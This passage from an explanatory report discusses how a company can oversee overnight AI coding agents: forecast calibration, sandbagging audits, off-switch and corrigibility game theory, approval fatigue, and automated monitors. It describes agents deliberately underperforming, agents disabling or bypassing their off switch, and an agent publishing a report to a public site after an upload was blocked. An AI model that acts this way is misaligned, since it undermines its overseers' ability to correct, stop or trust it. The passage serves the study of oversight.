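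A verifiable milestone is progress that the company can check for itself. For the invoice fault, the company could require the agent to first write a test that reproduces the wrong total. The company can run the test on the old code for a fraction of a cent and see it fail. The principal in Green and Taylor's contract couldn't see the first breakthrough, but the failing test shows the company part of it.

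A milestone predicts success better the more successful and failed runs differ in how often they reach it. Suppose 80% of repairs succeed, and that 90% of the successful runs produce the test within the first 50 cents of spending, compared with 30% of the others. At that point, a run that has produced the test has a 92% chance of success, and a run that hasn't has a 36% chance. The agent may also write a test that fails for the wrong reason, such as a misspelled name, or one that covers only a single pair of discounts. An engineer has to define the milestone well enough to exclude such tests, and this is usually most of the work of using one.

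A different model can review the work, but the reviewers described in the previous section were lenient or close to guessing. Using two of them helps less than it appears to, because they may miss the same bad repairs. If each misses 30% of bad repairs, both miss only 9% when their mistakes are independent, but up to 30% when their mistakes overlap. A reviewer is more useful if the company asks it for a test that the repair fails, because the company can run the test instead of trusting the reviewer's verdict.

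Forecasts can also come from logs, as with TokenCast. Hathidara found that a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output separated successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. In two of three environments, the formula matched or beat a trained agent's confidence. But such a formula works mostly because long attempts tend to fail. In the first three steps, the step number alone did no better than chance.

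A principal with access to a model's token probabilities can also measure how uncertain the model was about each word. This measure predicted success better than stated confidence for Hathidara's agent before training, but worse afterward. Most customers of commercial models would have to rely on the logs.

### Deliberate understatement

All the checks so far are for catching agents that overstate what they can do. An agent could also hide what it can do, either by asking for more than it needs or by underperforming on purpose. Padded requests are fairly easy to detect. If the agent asks for $10 for each of 100 repairs, the company can give a random 20 of them only $4. If those 20 succeed about as often as the others, the requests were too high, whether the agent padded them or made a mistake.

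Hidden ability is harder to detect because a strong agent that holds back can get the same score as a weak agent that does its best. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied the problem as a contest between two teams. The first team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and the second team had to identify them. On at least one test, each of these models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 samples. The first team could also build models that looked suspicious but were not hiding any ability, so that the second team couldn't win by flagging every weak model. The password-trained models are an imperfect stand-in for models that decide to underperform on their own, because the researchers trained them to do it.

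A company has no password, but it can make a similar comparison by running 100 old repairs twice, once with a note that good results will lead to tighter limits and once with an unrelated sentence of the same length. The unrelated sentence serves as a placebo, as in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues. The company then counts only the repairs whose result differed between the two runs. If 12 succeeded only without the note and 2 only with it, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. A split of 20 and 10 has the same 10-point gap, but chance would produce one at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

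A clear difference would show that the agent responds to the stakes, but it wouldn't prove a deliberate plan. If there is no difference, the agent may still be holding back in both conditions.

### A protocol for the overnight repairs

The company can combine these methods into a routine that costs little per repair:

1. **Ask before the start.** Let the agent read the code and try to reproduce the fault, so that it isn't guessing from the fault report alone. Then ask for the chance that it will succeed within $4, the budget that would suffice nine times in ten if it can do the repair at all, and the most likely obstacle.
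2. **Record the answers.** Save them outside the agent's reach before the repair begins, together with the type of fault and the versions of the model and the harness.
3. **Compare them with what happened.** Success should mean that an engineer accepted the repair, not that the agent said it was done. Let a random few runs go past the cap, and attempt a random few of the repairs the agent expects to fail.
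4. **Correct the next forecasts.** Use the record to convert each stated number into a realistic one.
5. **Ask again at milestones**, such as when the agent has a failing test and when its fix passes all the tests. Keep a separate record for each stage, because an agent's confidence may be too high by different amounts at different points.

After 200 repairs, the record might look like this:

| Chance the agent stated | Repairs | Succeeded | Success rate |
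|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 85% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The agent's average forecast was 87%, and 80% of the repairs succeeded. Its Brier score is 0.149, slightly better than the 0.160 the company would get by forecasting 80% every time, so the forecasts are worth keeping. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its group improves the score on these repairs to 0.143. If the corrected forecasts had still scored worse than 0.160 on new repairs, the company could have stopped asking for forecasts and saved the tokens. The last group has only 40 repairs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 70%.

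The company can correct stated budgets in the same way. It divides the actual cost of each completed repair by the budget the agent stated. If nine in ten of these ratios are below 1.8, it multiplies the agent's future stated budgets by 1.8, so a stated budget of $2 becomes $3.60.

Asking an agent for a new estimate at two or three milestones is enough. When Ouyang and colleagues asked after every call, the questions used more tokens than the answers saved.

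## When should the principal overrule the agent?

Even with corrected forecasts, the company has to decide when to follow the agent's judgement and when to override it by stopping the agent, making it continue or changing its limit.

### What a report is worth

Suppose a repair has reached its cap, and the company could extend the budget by $8 to win a repair worth $20. The extension pays if the chance of success is above 8/20, or 40%. Only 30% of such extensions succeed, so without further information the company should refuse. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

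The agent now reports that it will succeed. In the past it has made this claim in 90% of the runs that succeeded, but also in 72% of those that failed. Out of 1,000 runs, 300 succeed and 700 fail, so the agent makes the claim 774 times (270 + 504) and is right 270 times. The claim raises the chance of success only from 30% to 35%, so the company should still refuse.

A stricter reviewer predicts success in 80% of the runs that succeed and 45% of those that fail. It predicts success 240 + 315 = 555 times and is right 240 times, or 43%. That is enough to justify the extension, even though the reviewer misses more of the successful runs than the agent does. To raise the chance of success from 30% to above 40%, a prediction of success has to be at least 1.56 times as common among runs that succeed as among runs that fail. The ratio is 1.25 for the agent and 1.78 for the reviewer.

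A report has value only if it can change the decision, and the agent's report doesn't change it here. The reviewer's report adds 36 cents per run on average, compared with $3.60 for a perfect forecast. The bug-hunting reviews that Kaddour and colleagues tested cost 52 cents each, so at that price the company would do better without the reviewer.

The same agent's report becomes useful if the extension costs only $4. The threshold is then 20%, so the company would extend every run by default. But when the agent does not claim success, the chance falls to 13%, and the company should stop. That saves 30 cents per run on average.

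### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks at the principal's decision from the agent's side. It studies a robot that can act at once and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action is.

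Suppose an agent wants to deploy a repair to the live product. The repair is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent waits for an engineer who never makes mistakes, the engineer approves the repair if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

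Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is fully rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. A robot that has the same goals as the human loses nothing when it is switched off, because a rational human switches it off only if the action would have been bad.

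If the engineer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the repair is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is above 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the game to two outcomes and a fixed chance that the human acts rationally. In the original paper, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

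The company can use the same formula to judge an approver. An engineer who errs 10% of the time raises the average value of a proposed repair from 1 to 5.7. One who errs half the time lowers it to 0.5, so the company should drop the approval step or find a better approver.

This assumes that waiting loses nothing. If a night's delay loses more than 6, the agent should act alone even if the engineer never makes mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that Freedman and Gleave had earlier found that the game's main results depend on free feedback.

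### When the principal is fallible or uninformed

One objection is that some people shouldn't be able to switch an agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends this to a robot that learns what a human wants from a series of orders. If the human isn't perfectly rational and the robot has an accurate model of the human, the robot does better by following its best estimate of what the human wants than by obeying every order. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by doing this, although it also learns more slowly.

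But the robot's model of what the human wants may be wrong. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose a coding agent's model of the company's wishes includes speed and passing tests but not readable code. An order to rewrite a working function would look like a mistake, and the agent might ignore it. Irrelevant extra features in the model make the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore want robots to decide for themselves in the long run, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

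The original game also gives the human all the information that the robot has, which is rarely true of an engineer who approves an agent's work. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is the old or the new type, while only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

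| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks and the human can't tell whether the agent's code is old or new, the human does best to approve only on the new system, which gives them an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, their average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Bypassing the off switch is therefore sometimes best, even when the human is perfectly rational.

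The outcome is better if the agent can tell the human which type of code it has. The human can then approve only the two good combinations, which gives an average of 2. Garber and colleagues show more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. So a request for approval should come with the evidence, such as the code change, the test results and the records the change would alter. Partial improvements in information or communication are less reliable. Garber and colleagues find cases in which giving the human more information, or adding a limited channel for messages, means that the agent defers less under the best policy.

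### When the agent is too certain

An agent also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident in its repair. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that estimates the chance of a good repair at *p* (above two thirds) should wait only if the engineer's error rate is below 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Agent's estimate that the repair is good | Engineer's error rate below which the agent should wait |
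|---|---|
| 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

Suppose the true chance is 70%, the agent believes it is 99%, and the engineer errs 10% of the time. The agent will calculate that it should act alone, which is really worth 1, when waiting would be worth 5.7. This is a serious weakness, given the overconfidence that researchers have measured in coding agents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". They add that an underconfident one will be ineffective, so making agents doubt everything is no solution. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when humans have limited rationality, the robot must have some uncertainty or it will disable its off switch.

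An agent can also be certain of the wrong goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a system with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its goal. In half of those cases, the error makes the system favor a disastrous action worth −50 points to the human. The system was built to learn from human orders, but it ignores the order to shut down because its faulty goal rates shutting down as worse. These disastrous cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human orders.

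Carey then adds a hard-wired rule that the system must shut down when told to. The human can now get 1 point when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. The rule requires only one small piece of code to be correct, whereas the off-switch argument requires the system's whole model of human wishes to be sound. The same reasoning supports a hard cap. The rule fails if the system finds a way around it, and in Carey's examples a faulty system does so even when avoiding the off switch brings only a small benefit.

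*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that an uncertain agent has a reason to keep its off switch, but lists further conditions. One, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised, is that the agent has no other way to learn what the human wants. If it does, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds to such problems by giving the agent safety goals separate from its task, including a penalty for disabling the switch. The paper proves that these goals guarantee deference in Garber and colleagues' version of the game, but the proof can't show that training would give a real model those goals.

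A coding agent doesn't calculate expected values before each command, so none of these games predicts what it will do. They are more useful to the company for deciding who should have the final say.

### Two kinds of override

A principal can overrule an agent by stopping it when it would continue, or by making it continue when it would stop. The second case gets less attention. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but also that machines sometimes refuse by mistake, and operators shouldn't accept those refusals.

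If everything the agent does is reversible, only money is at stake, and the threshold for continuing doesn't depend on what the agent wants. In the $8 example, continuing a hopeless run wastes $8, and ending a run that would have succeeded forgoes a gain of $12. The company should continue if the chance of success is above 40% and stop if it is below. The agent's wish matters only as evidence of that chance. The lack of a claim of success was stronger evidence than a claim, lowering the estimate from 30% to 13%, whereas a claim raised it only to 35%.

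The company therefore needs little reason to stop an agent, but it needs a specific reason, one it can check, to override an agent's decision to stop. If the agent stops to avoid running out of context, and the log shows that most of its context window is free, the company can tell it to carry on. If it stops because it lacks a password, the company can supply one. Telling it to "try harder" adds no information, and the agent may respond by working around the obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

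The risk of an irreversible action can cancel the expected gain from an extension. Suppose the agent's next step could destroy invoice records that would cost $5,000 to recreate. Even with a 90% chance of success, the extension gains only 0.9 × $20 − $8 = $10 on average, and a 1-in-500 risk of losing the records carries an expected loss of the same amount.

| | Stopping an agent that wants to continue | Pushing on an agent that wants to stop |
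|---|---|---|
| If the principal is right | Saves money or prevents damage | Gains a repair the agent would have abandoned |
| If wrong, and actions are reversible | Delays or loses a good repair | Wastes the extra budget |
| If wrong, and actions are irreversible | May miss a deadline or leave a change half-finished | May cause the damage the agent was avoiding |

When an action can't be undone, it makes sense to let either side veto it. The engineer can block a deletion the agent wants, and if the agent objects to a deletion the engineer ordered, someone checks the objection before anything is deleted. This prevents some good actions, but missing one does little harm compared with losing records permanently.

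Stopping an agent isn't always safe, although the off-switch game gives it a value of zero. If an agent has converted half of a company's invoices to a new format, stopping it may leave the product unable to read either half. For such work, the company should decide whether to allow the task before it starts, and give the agent points at which it can be stopped without harm.

### How people supervise agents

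In practice, people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

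Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. It concedes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The data don't show whether the interruptions were justified.

Many interruptions aren't really disputes. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are the two situations from the theory: the human knows something the agent doesn't, or the agent is using more resources than the human wants.

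Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In 12% of cases it needed credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude classified the sessions, so these percentages are approximate.

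All of this comes from sessions with a person at the keyboard, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Nobody is there to interrupt the overnight repairs, so the company has to decide in advance which events should stop a run.

### Approval fatigue

An approver helps only by rejecting bad actions, and people who approve many requests seem to stop reading them. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

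With the invented payoffs of the off-switch example, an approver with these rates adds little. If the engineer rejects 3% of good repairs and catches 13.6% of bad ones, waiting for approval is worth about 1.6, compared with 1 for acting without approval and 7 for waiting for a faultless approver.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding the human testers as a second check would have helped little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands auto mode missed.

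Anthropic sells this product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safer, but he points to the 11% that auto mode missed and wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

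Automated checks can reduce the number of requests. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar mode, reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but an engineer probably makes better use of their time by reading the plan for a repair than by approving each of its fifty commands.

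Reviewing irreversible actions is another good use of an engineer's attention. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made by its customers' agents are irreversible. At that rate, a night with 5,000 tool calls would include 40 to review, which would take two hours at three minutes each. Approving all 5,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly 14 hours.

Bara (2026) warns of two further problems in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that include AI. Reviewers give less scrutiny to work that looks polished, and those who rarely do the work themselves slowly lose the ability to spot errors. The second point draws on research into automation in aviation and medicine, but Bara hasn't tested the framework. The company can measure both problems by occasionally adding harmless fakes of dangerous requests to the engineer's queue, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the engineer catches.

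### Authority and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader framework in which delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, and the amount of oversight depends on the task. Tasks that are easy to verify require less trust in the agent, while critical or irreversible tasks require stricter control.

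Several of their ideas come from research on human organisations:

- **Trust calibration** means trusting an agent as much as its actual abilities justify. The company's record of past forecasts serves this purpose.
- **Span of control** is the number of workers one manager can supervise well. For agents, it depends on how many an engineer can oversee without tiring and missing errors.
- **The zone of indifference** is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in its context, and to ask a person if necessary. This matters most when agents delegate to other agents, because each can pass on a misunderstanding.
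- **The authority gradient**, a term from aviation, is the difference in authority and experience between two people. If it is too steep, the junior one may not mention a problem. A model trained to be agreeable may similarly carry out a bad order without objecting.

The last of these is in tension with Tomašev and colleagues' call, in the same proposal, for steeper authority gradients when a task is irreversible, which is when an unspoken objection would do the most harm. The company can avoid the conflict by separating the right to decide from the right to object. The engineer has the final say on whether to delete the old invoices, but the agent must first list any reason not to. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it, so it offers no evidence of how well such arrangements work.

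### The principal's right of control

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the legal definition of agency in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. One person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, may act on the principal's behalf and affect the principal's legal relations, "subject to the principal's right of control". The definition doesn't make this right depend on who knows more, so a principal is entitled to overrule a better-informed agent, even if doing so may be unwise.

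Desai and Riedl don't think courts should simply treat AI agents as human ones, because incentives and penalties don't work on software the way they do on people. Instead, they use agency law as a specification, a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to satisfy it. For example, a company can keep an agent within its authority by restricting the interfaces through which it reaches other programs. If the invoicing system rejects all deletion requests from the agent, the company doesn't have to rely on the agent to obey or on an engineer to be watching.

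They also find that computer science has paid too little attention to an agent's duty of loyalty, which includes avoiding conflicts of interest. If a repair agent's developer earns money from every token, the agent has an obvious potential conflict when it recommends a larger budget. They propose that agents explain themselves before acting as well as afterwards, so that users can correct them.

The timing matters because an agent's actions can create obligations that the company owes to other people. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was liable for wrong advice its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger. If a repair agent emails customers a discount by mistake, the company may have to honour it even if it stops the agent immediately.
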